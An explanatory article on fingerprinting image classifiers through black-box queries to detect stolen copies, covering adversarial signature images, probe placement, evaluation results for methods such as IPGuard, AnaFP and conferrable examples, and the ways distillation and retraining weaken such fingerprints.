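# Fingerprinting Neural Networks with Adversarial and Ordinary Probe Images

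## What does it mean to fingerprint a model that can only be queried?

Model fingerprinting tests whether two neural networks share an origin by comparing their answers to the same inputs. The tester does not inspect the inside of the suspect network, and usually cannot. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return the name of what it shows. The main use is proving ownership. Training an accurate classifier takes labelled data, computing power and expertise, which gives others a reason to steal one. *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023) adds another use, which is identifying the model that a competitor runs or that an attacker plans to target.

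Suppose a company has trained a classifier that recognises a thousand kinds of object. A rival then opens an online service that does the same job about as well and makes some of the same odd mistakes. The company wants to know whether the service runs a copy of its network, but it has only black-box access, which means it can upload pictures and read the replies. With white-box access, it could see the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its gradients (how the output responds to small changes), and could simply compare the weights with its own. The rival has no reason to allow that. The company can therefore run its own network, the known model, freely, but can only query the rival's network, the suspect model.

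The replies may contain little information. Many services return a top-k output, which lists the k most probable classes in order, without their probabilities. With k = 1, the reply is a single label, such as "tabby cat". With 1,000 classes and k = 3, there are nearly a billion possible replies, though few are plausible for any given picture. Maho and his co-authors use k values of 1, 3 and 5, which they describe as usual for commercial services.

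### A map with borders

We can picture every possible image as a point on a sheet of paper, with similar images close together. A classifier colours the sheet, one colour per class, and the line where the colour changes is its decision boundary. (The real space has one dimension for every pixel value, about 150,000 for a typical photograph, but two are enough to show the idea.) Suppose we move a photograph of a cat by the shortest step that takes it across the boundary into the "fox" region. A person still sees a cat, but the network now classifies the image as "fox". The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) write the search for such an image x̂ as minimising ‖x − x̂‖, its distance from the original x, subject to f(x̂) ≠ y, where f is the network and y the correct label.

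Two networks trained separately on the same photographs label most images the same way, but their decision boundaries are not in quite the same places, so an image that falls between the two boundaries gets a different label from each network. A copy of a network has the same boundaries, perhaps slightly shifted. Fingerprinting means choosing images whose labels show which network's boundaries a model has.

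### Why separately trained networks differ

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them on small batches of pictures, usually in shuffled order. Many settings of the weights fit the pictures about equally well, so two runs end up with different ones. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained one design ten times on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Every run got about 76% of the test pictures right, yet pairs of runs disagreed on 15.2% of them. The disagreement was 5.9% among correctly classified pictures and 44.8% among misclassified ones.

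They also looked for the cause of disagreement between training runs, using the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset. With nothing held fixed, two runs disagreed on 8.0% of pictures. Using the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while using the same picture order alone made almost no difference. Fixing both gave identical networks on an ordinary processor, but 3.7% disagreement remained on a graphics processor, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

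In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all of this noise from two training runs, then changed as little as a single weight early in one of them. The runs still diverged. The same change made later in training did not have that effect. Pre-trained networks were also orders of magnitude more stable than networks that started from random weights, though how much more varied considerably between tasks. This is probably why fingerprinting can work. Chance makes separately trained networks diverge early in training, and a thief who copies the weights starts after that stage.

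The maps do partly agree, though. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues took flat slices through the space of pictures, each passing through three training images, and compared the classes that networks assigned to points on them. Two separate runs of ResNet-18, a common design, gave the same class at about 84% of the points. The fraction of pictures on which two classifiers disagree also can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so few pictures can tell two nearly perfect classifiers apart. Maho and his co-authors accept this as a limit of their method.

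### What happens to a copy

People who steal a network usually change it, sometimes to disguise it and sometimes to save memory or computation. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, pruning sets the less important weights to zero, and fine-tuning trains the network a little further on new pictures. All three shift the boundaries between the network's classes. Compressing each picture before it reaches the network, for example as a JPEG, leaves the boundaries in place but changes where the picture lies relative to them. From outside, the two effects can look much the same.

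Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model's outputs have changed. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiseleva (2026) reduced the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier to 6 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.29 percentage points, but 5.3% of all answers changed, as did 24.5% of answers for pictures near a boundary. Changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) tested mammogram classifiers with 8-bit weights. Their Wide ResNet-50 lost one point of accuracy and their VGG-16 lost about two, yet class probabilities moved substantially on 211 of 1,152 predictions for the ResNet and on 56 for the VGG.

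Pruning a network changes its answers on some kinds of picture more than others. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared thirty ordinary ImageNet networks with thirty in which they had pruned 90% of the weights. The two groups' most common answers differed on about 10% of test pictures. The pruned networks were trained from scratch, so this figure doesn't measure how much a pruned copy differs from its original, but the same kinds of picture seem to be affected in both cases. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of the affected pictures required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

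Two results give reason to be wary of the naive test, which is to count how many ordinary pictures two models answer differently. In another of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, with a larger network, two separate runs disagreed on 5.7% of pictures. Kiseleva's quantized copy disagreed with its original on 5.3%. The networks are not the same, so nobody has measured an overlap. The test's result also depends heavily on which pictures one counts and how.

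### Two demands, and a thief with limits

A fingerprint therefore has to satisfy two demands. It must be robust, so that it still matches after somebody has modified the copy, and it must be unique, so that it does not match models with no link to the original. Yang and colleagues write both down for a probe image x\*, a picture sent to the suspect, with expected answer y\*:

- Robustness: P′(x\*) = y\* for every model P′ derived from the known model P.
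- Uniqueness: I(x\*) ≠ y\* for every independently trained model I.

Both sets of models are infinite, so researchers can only check each condition on a sample of models. Meeting one condition also makes the other harder to meet. Other networks are likely to classify a point near the known model's decision boundary differently, but a small shift of that boundary in a copy will put the point on the wrong side.

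A claim that a fingerprint is robust must specify how the thief may modify the model. Maho and colleagues allow any modification that lowers accuracy by less than 15% of its original value, so a classifier that starts at 80% must stay above 68%. The suspect model must perform the same task as the original. The thief lacks the resources to train an accurate model from scratch. A model trained that way would be unrelated to the original, so there would be no copying to detect. The tester has the original model and a set of test images.

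*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder opponent, a thief who never has access to the victim's weights. In model extraction, the thief sends images to the victim's service and trains a new network on the answers. If that network starts from its own random weights, the owner can no longer rely on the argument that thieves start from the end of training.

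A variant is a model made by modifying another, and a family is an original model together with its variants. Maho and his co-authors built 1,046 variants from 35 off-the-shelf ImageNet classifiers. They also define narrower families, such as all the pruned versions of one original, for a tester who wants to know how the thief modified the model as well as which original it came from.

### Different questions to put to a suspect

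The company in the example suspects that the service's model belongs to a particular family and wants a yes or no answer. Testing that single hypothesis is called detection. If the company had no specific family in mind and wanted to know which of many the model belongs to, the task would be identification. The result is then a family name, or an abstention if the evidence is too weak. Identification is harder because each additional family is another chance to be wrong.

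Ownership cases require a robust fingerprint, one that still matches after the model has been modified. A hospital that has approved a classifier may instead want to check that the supplier's server still runs exactly that version. For this it needs a fragile fingerprint, which stops matching after the slightest modification. The probes that work for this check are therefore unsuitable for an ownership test.

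### Watermarks are something else

An owner can also plan ahead and watermark the model. In a common form of watermarking, the owner retrains the network to give chosen wrong labels on a set of pictures, keeps both the pictures and the labels secret, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same wrong labels. Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged, so an owner can fingerprint a classifier that is already in circulation without risking its performance. Researchers do not always use the two terms consistently. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) classifies some methods that their designers called fingerprinting as watermarking, because the designers had altered the training.

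Maho and his co-authors "strongly disagree" with researchers who say that the convenience of fingerprinting makes watermarks obsolete. No fingerprint, including theirs, comes with a formal guarantee about what is in the black box, while watermarks are meant to provide a certain level of assurance.

### Choosing, recording, deciding

Godinot and colleagues break every fingerprinting method into three stages, which makes a crowded literature much easier to read.

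The tester first chooses the queries, which may be adversarial images or benign (ordinary, unmodified) ones. IPGuard, a 2021 method, uses adversarial images placed near the known model's decision boundary. FBI, the method of Maho and his co-authors, uses benign images and needs around a hundred queries, while one method in the comparison by Godinot and colleagues uses between 1,000 and 128,000. A long burst of strange images may well alert the suspect model's operator.

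The next step is to represent the model's answers. The simplest representation is the raw list of labels. One can also record how the answers to different pictures relate, for instance whether a photograph and its altered copy get the same label.

Last, the tester compares the two representations and decides whether to flag the suspect. Often the tester computes a distance, such as the share of mismatched labels or, in FBI, a score based on mutual information, and flags the suspect when the distance falls below a threshold. Other methods learn the decision. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small scoring function for each probe, averages the scores, and flags the suspect when the average is high enough. In practice, the tester sets the threshold for either kind of method by running the procedure on models known to be unrelated.

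### How often a flag is right

The true positive rate is the share of real copies that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated models flagged. A more lenient threshold raises both. Because a false accusation of theft is harmful, Godinot and colleagues report the true positive rate at 5% false positives, which makes methods comparable.

It does not say how likely a flagged model is to be a copy. That depends on how common copies are among the models tested. If a share p of the suspects are copies, and the test has true positive rate T and false positive rate F, then the share of flagged models that are copies is

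pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The detection experiment of Maho and his co-authors had 1,081 positive cases, in which the suspect belonged to the named family, and 36,754 negative ones. A test with a true positive rate (T) of 95% and a false positive rate (F) of 5% would flag about 1,027 of the positives and 1,838 of the negatives, so only 36% of its flags would be correct. If an owner used the same test to screen 1,000 online services, ten of which ran a copy, it would catch nine or ten of the copies and wrongly flag about fifty other services, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise this to about one in two.

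The 5% is an estimate based on whatever unrelated models the tester managed to collect, and a rival's honestly trained classifier may resemble the known model more than those did. A company testing a single rival can trust a match more than an owner who screens a thousand services, because it had grounds for suspicion before it sent the first picture. A good part of its confidence therefore comes from those grounds rather than from the test.

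## How can adversarial images serve as a model's signature?

An owner can make a match more convincing by using adversarial examples instead of ordinary photographs, most of which any competent classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example made for the known model should change the labels given by its copies but by few other models. Such a picture is called a signature image, and the fingerprint is a set of these images stored with the known model's labels.

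In *IPGuard* (preprint 2019, conference paper 2021), Cao, Jia and Gong set the pattern that most later methods follow. They wanted an alternative to watermarking, which lowers a model's accuracy. They report that one watermarking scheme lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 0.5% when it embedded just twenty marked images.

### How IPGuard makes a signature image

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class and returns the class with the highest one. Zᵢ(x) denotes the logit of class i on image x. The decision boundary consists of the images on which two classes tie for the highest logit. Random sampling would almost never find one, because the boundary fills a negligible part of the space of images. IPGuard therefore starts from some image and moves it toward the boundary.

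The starting image can be a training photograph or pure random noise. Let i be the class that the known model gives it. The tester picks a second class j, either at random or by taking the class with the lowest logit, and then adjusts the pixels to minimise

ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x)),

where the maximum runs over all classes t other than i and j, and ReLU(s) equals s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term reaches 0 once class j leads class i by at least k. The second is 0 as long as no other class scores higher than i. When the whole expression is 0, the known model ranks j first and i second, so the image lies on the j side of the border between those two classes. The margin k sets how far inside it lies.

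Suppose the known model scores a photograph 9 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", its least likely class. With k = 1, the first term is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 and the second is 0. After a few adjustments, the scores might be 4.0 for "cat", 3.1 for "dog" and 5.2 for "truck". "Truck" now leads "cat" by 1.2, both terms are 0, and the search stops. With k = 3, the search would have to continue because the lead is less than 3.

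The tester uses the gradient of this expression to find each adjustment. Cao and colleagues capped the search at 1,000 steps, but most searches needed only a few. They repeated the search from different starting images and with different class pairs until they had 100 signature images. Making 10,000 images instead hardly improved the results.

Testing a suspect is much simpler. The owner submits the 100 images to it and records the matching rate, the share of images that the suspect and the known model label the same way. If the rate reaches a chosen threshold, the owner flags the suspect. This works even if a service returns only its top label.

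### How far past the boundary?

The margin k matters because a probe can be too close to the boundary or too far from it. In a one-dimensional toy example, every image is a point on a line, and the known model labels points to the left of 0 "cat" and points to the right "fox". Two variants of this model have their boundaries at −0.1 and 0.1. The boundaries of unrelated models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The known model labels a probe to the right of 0 "fox", and another model gives the same label whenever its boundary lies to the left of the probe.

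| Position of probe | Variants that match | Unrelated models that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 of 2 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 98% |

The probe at 0.05 misses the variant whose boundary has moved to 0.1, while the probe at 0.3 detects both variants. Moving it out to 2 would detect no more variants, because 0.3 already detects them all, and nearly every unrelated model would match too. The best position is a little beyond the furthest boundary that any variant is likely to have.

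Even there, matching a single probe is weak evidence when 62% of unrelated models also match it, so methods use many probes. If an unrelated model's answers to 100 such probes were independent, it would match about 62 of them, give or take 5, and a threshold of 90 matches would almost never flag it. In practice, a model that resembles the known one on one picture tends to resemble it on others, so 100 probes provide less information than they would if the answers were independent.

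The toy example is too pessimistic in centring the unrelated boundaries on the known model's own boundary. An adversarial search follows the known model's gradient, so it moves in a direction where that model's answer changes unusually soon. Other models' answers aren't especially likely to change at the same place. If the unrelated boundaries were centred on 2 instead of 0, the probe at 0.3 would match only about 4% of them, which is much closer to the result for real networks.

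### IPGuard's results

Cao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They made copies of the known model by fine-tuning it, by resetting its last layer and retraining, and by pruning it. They pruned either single weights or whole filters, the small pattern detectors inside an image network, in steps until accuracy had dropped by more than 3%.

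For each CIFAR dataset, they also trained 50 networks with the known model's design, starting from new random weights, along with 20 networks of other designs and 10 random forests, which are not neural networks. For ImageNet, they used ten public networks.

| Dataset | Known model | Copies | Lowest matching rate of a copy | Unrelated models | Highest matching rate of an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
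| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 15 | 71% | 80 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-22-4 | 14 | 99% | 80 | 2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, any threshold between 10% and 71% would have sorted all 95 models correctly. The copy with the lowest match rate, 71%, was missing seven sixteenths of the filters in each pruned layer and had lost about three points of accuracy. Most of the other copies matched on every image.

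In the same experiments, Cao and colleagues also tested older methods of making adversarial examples, and the results show the distance trade-off in real networks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of fixed size and can land far past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, its images matched 74% to 92% of the time on copies, but also 78% of the time on one unrelated network. An iterative version takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the label changes. Its images matched at most 3% of the time on unrelated networks, but only 9% of the time on the most heavily pruned copy. The pattern is less clear on ImageNet, where the one-step images matched 82% of the time on the copy with the fewest filters removed but at most 1% of the time on the other two filter-pruned copies.

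The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label with a chosen margin, did as well as IPGuard. To score each method, Cao and colleagues took the share of copies flagged or the share of unrelated models cleared, whichever was lower, at every threshold and averaged the results. A perfect method scores 1. IPGuard scored 0.94, 1.00 and 0.98 on the three datasets and Carlini–Wagner scored 0.95, 1.00 and 0.99, while neither of the gradient sign methods exceeded 0.65. But Carlini–Wagner took about 34 hours to make a hundred ImageNet probes and IPGuard took about two, because IPGuard doesn't try to keep the change small. A signature image doesn't have to fool a person, so a visible change does no harm unless the suspect's operator is looking for one.

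These are very good results, but they cover fewer cases than they seem to. All ten unrelated ImageNet networks had a different design from the known model, because Cao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train more ResNet50s. The ImageNet result therefore doesn't cover an honest rival who trains the same design on the same pictures. They also left out model extraction, one form of which, knowledge distillation (training a new network to reproduce the original's outputs), they named as a possible way to evade the test.

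### AnaFP: calculating the distance

Cao and colleagues chose k by testing which value separated the models best. In AnaFP, published in March 2026, Yang and colleagues used what the owner can measure about copies and unrelated models to derive limits on the distance.

Yang and colleagues start from photographs that the known model classifies with great confidence, which they call anchors. For their image datasets, the correct class's logit had to exceed the runner-up's by at least 8. Unrelated models will probably classify such a photograph correctly too, and by a comfortable margin. For each anchor x, they use the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest change δ that alters the known model's answer. The image x + δ lies on the decision boundary, where almost any modification of the model could flip the label. They therefore go further in the same direction and use x + τδ as the probe,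 where τ is called the stretch factor. At τ = 1.5, the probe is 50% farther from the anchor than x + δ is.

Robustness sets a lower bound on τ. Suppose that no modification changes any logit at the probe by more than ε. In the worst case, the new label's logit falls by ε in the copy and the original label's logit rises by ε. The copy still prefers the new label if the known model's lead for it exceeds 2ε. Near the boundary, that lead grows roughly in proportion to the distance past it, at a rate c, the length of the gradient there. The lead is therefore about (τ − 1)c‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and the condition becomes

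τ > 1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖).

Uniqueness sets an upper bound. Suppose that every unrelated model gives the anchor its original label with a lead of at least m, and that its logits change by at most L per unit of distance. Between the anchor and the probe, a distance of τ‖δ‖, the original label's logit can fall by at most Lτ‖δ‖ and a competing logit can rise by at most the same amount. The unrelated model therefore keeps the original label, and fails to match, as long as

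τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

In terms of distance, the probe must lie at least 2ε/c past the known model's boundary and less than m/(2L) from the anchor. Suppose, for illustration, that ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 4, ε = 0.2, m = 6 and L = 3. The boundary is then 0.5 from the anchor, and the probe must lie at least 0.1 past it but less than 1.0 from the anchor, so any τ between 1.2 and 2 works. If the thief's modifications could shift logits by 1.1 instead of 0.2, the lower bound on τ would rise to 2.1, no τ would satisfy both conditions, and the owner would have to discard that photograph. A good anchor is close to the known model's boundary and far from those of other models.

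Yang and colleagues overstate the result by presenting it as a theorem that guarantees robustness and uniqueness for any τ in the interval. The lower bound relies on a straight-line approximation near the boundary, and its proof compares only the new label with the original one, so a modified copy could still assign the image to a third class.

### Estimating the bounds

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows ε, m or L, since each is a worst case over infinitely many models. Yang and colleagues estimate them from two small pools, one of six copies made by fine-tuning and distillation and the other of six networks trained from scratch. None of these models appears in the later tests.

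Taking the worst case proved too strict, even within these small pools. When they set m at the 20th percentile of the observed values and L at the 80th, no CIFAR-10 photograph yielded a valid probe. The medians gave 56 probes and good results. Much looser limits gave 1,158 probes but worse results, because many of the probes were poor. They recommend loosening the percentiles until 20 to 100 probes remain, and they used different settings for different datasets.

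So the upper bound that produces usable probes describes a mid-range unrelated model, and the owner still has to tune a setting. But the calculation adapts the distance to each photograph, which seems to help. Results were worse when Yang and colleagues instead gave every probe the same gap between its two highest class probabilities.

The lower bound is also circular, because ε depends on the probe's position, which depends on τ. They therefore try 500 evenly spaced values of τ between 1 and the upper bound. They keep the values that satisfy both conditions and choose the one farthest from its nearer bound, which leaves some room for errors in the estimates.

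### How well AnaFP works

For each dataset, the tests used 120 copies and 120 models trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen unrelated model. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP reached 0.957 and IPGuard, which they ran on the same models, reached 0.715. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.893 and 0.725. The CIFAR-10 results varied a great deal with what the thief had done:

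| Modification (CIFAR-10) | AUC of AnaFP | AUC of IPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.741 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.671 |
| Further training on adversarial examples | 0.983 | 0.616 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.559 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.596 |

AnaFP detects copies with modified weights well but distilled copies poorly. At one threshold it caught 80% of the distilled CIFAR-10 copies but also flagged 22% of the unrelated models. On CIFAR-100 its AUC for distilled copies was 0.596. This fits the reasoning behind the method, because a distilled network has learned the known model's answers on ordinary pictures, but its decision boundaries don't have to match the known model's near crafted ones.

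IPGuard's scores are harder to explain. In its designers' tests, fine-tuned copies matched on every image, but here fine-tuning lowered its score to 0.741. The fine-tuning here ran for 200 passes through the data, which may be much heavier than in the original tests, and the unrelated networks came in ten designs. Methods also tend to do worse when a competing team runs them. I would not trust either set of figures as a general measure of IPGuard. It also compared poorly with ordinary photographs in *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022).

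AnaFP took 33 minutes to make the probes for a ResNet-18 on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about one minute for IPGuard. That is hardly an obstacle for an owner who does this once per model. The pools can also be small, since results improved little beyond six models in each.

### Other ways to place the probes

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Chang, 2021) uses DeepFool, an older algorithm for making adversarial examples, to reach the boundary. DeepFool treats the network's boundaries as straight, which makes the distance to them easy to calculate. For example, if one class's score leads another's by 6, and moving in the steepest direction closes that gap by 3 per unit of distance, the boundary is 2 units away. The algorithm steps to the nearest boundary, recalculates because real boundaries curve, and repeats until the label changes.

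Wang and Chang report that their probes detected every copy and flagged no unrelated model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They also report that the probes were about 130 times faster to make, on average, than those of two earlier fingerprinting methods. The speedup follows from the geometry and will probably hold up better than the perfect detection. IPGuard also separated its own test models perfectly, but it did not do so in Yang and colleagues' tests.

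A probe only needs to lie beyond the boundaries of likely variants, so it helps to have some variants when crafting one. *AFA* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) imitates them with dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network. If the owner leaves dropout on while crafting an image, each step of the search uses a slightly different network, and an image that keeps its label throughout is likely to keep it on a real variant too. In the toy example, this amounts to generating boundaries at −0.1 and 0.1 without pruning or fine-tuning anything. According to the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), AFA also uses imitation networks of this kind to set the threshold on the matching rate. However, dropout may not move the boundaries the way a thief's modifications would. AnaFP instead uses a pool of real copies, which takes more computation.

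Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, argue that any single point is too sensitive to small shifts of the decision boundary, so they use a path of adversarial images that crosses several boundaries. Their method had an AUC of 0.878 in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, second to AnaFP. Lukas et al. (2021), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, select adversarial images that transfer to copies of the model but not to unrelated models.

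### Networks that do not classify

All of these methods rely on boundaries between classes. A network that predicts a drug dose or generates a picture has no such boundaries. *MetaV* (2022) points out that adversarial examples also have no direct counterpart in these tasks. TAFA (2021) extends fingerprinting to these networks by using a different kind of boundary.

Many networks consist of units that apply the ReLU function from IPGuard's formula. Each unit outputs 0 until its input becomes positive and then passes the input on. As a result, if we move along a straight line through the space of inputs, the output also follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off, where it bends. The weights determine where the bends are, whether the output is a class score, a dose or a pixel. According to *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, TAFA uses inputs computed by linear programming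 (a standard way to solve problems with straight-line constraints), the activations of the first layer's ReLU units, and a check on points along a line.

TAFA was tested on a classifier of skin lesions, a network that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a generator of clothing pictures. But a bend is visible only in a numerical output, so a service that returns only a label would hide it. Networks built from other kinds of unit may have no sharp bends. The survey also lists TAFA's verification as partly white-box, whereas IPGuard needs only queries.

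### Who can make a signature image

Crafting probes normally requires white-box access to the known model, because the gradients that guide the search come from its weights. The suspect is needed only once the probes are finished, and checking it normally requires only black-box access. The survey lists this combination for a little over half of its methods, including IPGuard, AFA and the DeepFool method. It suits an owner, who already has the weights, but not an outsider who can only query both models, such as a journalist who wonders whether two companies sell the same classifier.

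*Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses this requirement as evidence of ownership. A third party picks any photograph, any class and a probability, say 0.3 for "teapot". The owner uses the known model's gradients to alter the photograph slightly, so that the model gives "teapot" a probability of 0.3 while still ranking the original class first. The third party sends the altered photograph to the suspect service. If the service also gives "teapot" a probability of about 0.3, the owner very probably holds the weights that the service is running. The owner doesn't have to reveal the model, and the service's operator sees a normal-looking picture with an unsurprising top label.

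They tried this on ImageNet with several ResNet and VGG networks, using 100 photographs for each. When the suspect was the same network, the probability was almost exactly the one requested. When it was a different network, the average error was about as large as the requested value, so the change had hardly any effect. The method requires a service that returns probabilities, and they tested it only on exact copies. Fine-tuning is likely to alter a precise probability more easily than a label, so a fine-tuned copy might well fail to match. A thief who kept the stolen weights could also pass the challenge as easily as the owner, because passing shows only that someone has the model, not that they trained it.

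## How can a probe match copies but not unrelated models?

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to mislead one network also misleads networks trained separately. A shared mistake is therefore not necessarily strong evidence of copying. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *FIT-Print* that fingerprints built from adversarial examples rely on the assumption that an independent model has a unique decision boundary.

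Lukas et al. had this problem even with CIFAR-10 probes designed not to transfer. Unrelated networks gave the same wrong label more than half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They suggest two reasons. A network that misclassifies a cat is more likely to label it "dog" than anything else, so two networks can easily make the same mistake independently. Networks trained on the same pictures also tend to share weaknesses.

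Probes very close to the known model's boundary, such as IPGuard's, transfer less to unrelated models, but they miss copies made by model extraction. When Lukas et al. trained new networks on the known model's labels, IPGuard's images matched 17.6% of the time on those copies and 16.3% of the time on unrelated networks. A useful probe needs a wrong label that a network learns from the known model and would rarely give otherwise.

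### Probes grown from noise

The simplest way to reduce transfer requires no other models. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the known model gives a chosen label, such as "strawberry", with near certainty. This requires no training pictures.

They then change the search in two ways. To help the probes still work on pruned copies, they add a little random noise to the known model's weights at each step, which imitates a modified copy. To reduce transfer to unrelated models, they filter out the broadest variations in brightness and colour and keep the finer texture. Networks rely heavily on the broad variations, so patterns in them transfer easily. The filter removes only about 0.4% of an image's frequency components.

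The known model was VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. The unrelated model was VGG-19, a very similar design that they treated as the worst case for transfer. These are the matching rates on 100 probes:

| Search | VGG-19 (unrelated) | Copy with 40% of weights pruned | Copy with 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 60% | 25% |
| With weight noise | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| With filter | 16% | 69% | 29% |
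| With both | 24% | 89% | 56% |

The plain probes matched the unrelated network more often than they matched the heavily pruned copy. Weight noise made the probes more robust but also more transferable. With seven times as much noise, 95% of the unfiltered probes and 98% of the filtered ones matched VGG-19. If an image keeps its label however the weights change, almost any network will label it the same way. Combining the filter with light noise worked best, but a test on one unrelated network gives little evidence of how often the method would falsely match others.

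### Conferrable examples

Lukas et al. measure transfer directly, on a set of copies and a set of unrelated models that the owner trains for the purpose. They call an adversarial example conferrable if its wrong label passes to copies of the known model but not to other models. For an image x and a wrong label t, the score is

(share of copies that answer t) × (1 − share of unrelated models that answer t).

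Suppose the owner has 18 copies and 18 unrelated models, as they did, and the label is "dog". If 17 copies and 3 unrelated models answer "dog", the score is 17/18 × 15/18, or about 0.79. An image that misleads all 36 models scores 0, and so does an image that misleads none. They kept only images that scored at least 0.95. A single exception lowers the score to 0.944, so an image has to mislead every copy and no unrelated model.

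The search needs gradients, but a count of models has none because it changes in whole-number steps. The method therefore replaces the two shares with the average probability that each set of models gives to the label. The search raises this smoother score, moves the known model's answer away from the original label, and keeps the copies' answers close to the known model's. Dropout, which AFA also uses, adds some variety to both sets.

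All 36 models in the main experiment were ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The copies learned from the known model's labels, and the unrelated models learned from the true labels. The probes were then tested on five new copies and five new unrelated models. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, the copies matched 85% of the time and the unrelated models 42%, for a score of 0.49. Raising the limit to 0.15 made the probes transfer better to copies and unrelated models alike, with match rates of 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24.

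An unrelated model therefore matches many conferrable probes, and the test depends on copies matching more of them. At a pixel limit of 0.025, the average match rate was about 30 points higher for copies than for unrelated models, and the threshold for flagging a suspect was 75%. On ten new retrained copies and unrelated models, the method had an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. The sample is small, and a test that wrongly flagged a quarter of all unrelated models would still flag none of ten about one time in eighteen.

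The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, pruning of up to 80% of the weights, retraining with other network designs, and three published extraction attacks. Three things weakened or removed it:

- **Adversarial training from scratch.** The thief trains a new network on the known model's labels and includes adversarial examples in the training. The matching rate fell to 15%. The new network was 89.8% accurate and the original was 89.3%, so the thief lost nothing.
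- **A pretrained start.** The thief takes a network trained on small ImageNet pictures and trains it further on CIFAR-10 pictures with the known model's labels. The network passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, which may have been too little training for it to pick up the known model's mistakes. The fingerprint survived when the thief had only a similar collection of pictures.
- **True labels.** The more correct labels the thief had, the lower the matching rate. The fingerprint held with up to half of them. A network trained mostly on true labels is arguably not much of a copy.

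They repeated the experiment on 100 ImageNet classes with several network designs. The copies made by extraction or retraining matched between 76% and 99% of the time, and the unrelated models between 34% and 61%.

### Making the search cheaper

Most of the computation in this method goes into training 36 extra networks. *MetaFinger* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2022) trains fewer and makes further networks from each one. It adds random noise to a network's weights and then fine-tunes it until its accuracy recovers, which takes much less computation than training a new network from scratch. It then adjusts training pictures until the noisy versions of the known model agree with one another and the unrelated networks answer differently. Six unrelated networks were enough for a gap of 93 points between the matching rates of copies and unrelated models, whereas even 15 gave poor results without the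 noisy versions. However, the copies in these tests had modified weights, and none were made by extraction.

The search can also be slow, because each image needs its own. In *GanFinger*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2023) instead train a generator, a network that takes any picture and outputs a small change to add to it. They train it to keep the change small while making the known model give the altered picture a chosen wrong label, 20 copies give answers close to the known model's, and 20 unrelated networks give different ones. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered pictures from originals, and the generator's training penalises changes that the discriminator detects. This makes the probes harder for a suspect's operator to spot.

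This method stores each altered picture with its original and sends both to the suspect. The score is the share of altered pictures on which the suspect repeats the known model's changed answer, minus the share of originals on which the two models disagree. With 100 pairs, a suspect that repeats 92 changed answers and disagrees on 5 originals scores 0.87, while one that repeats 20 and disagrees on 11 scores 0.09. An altered picture counts only if the known model's answer changed. Otherwise an owner could pass off ordinary pictures as a fingerprint, and unrelated networks agreed with the known model on 87% to 90% of ordinary pictures.

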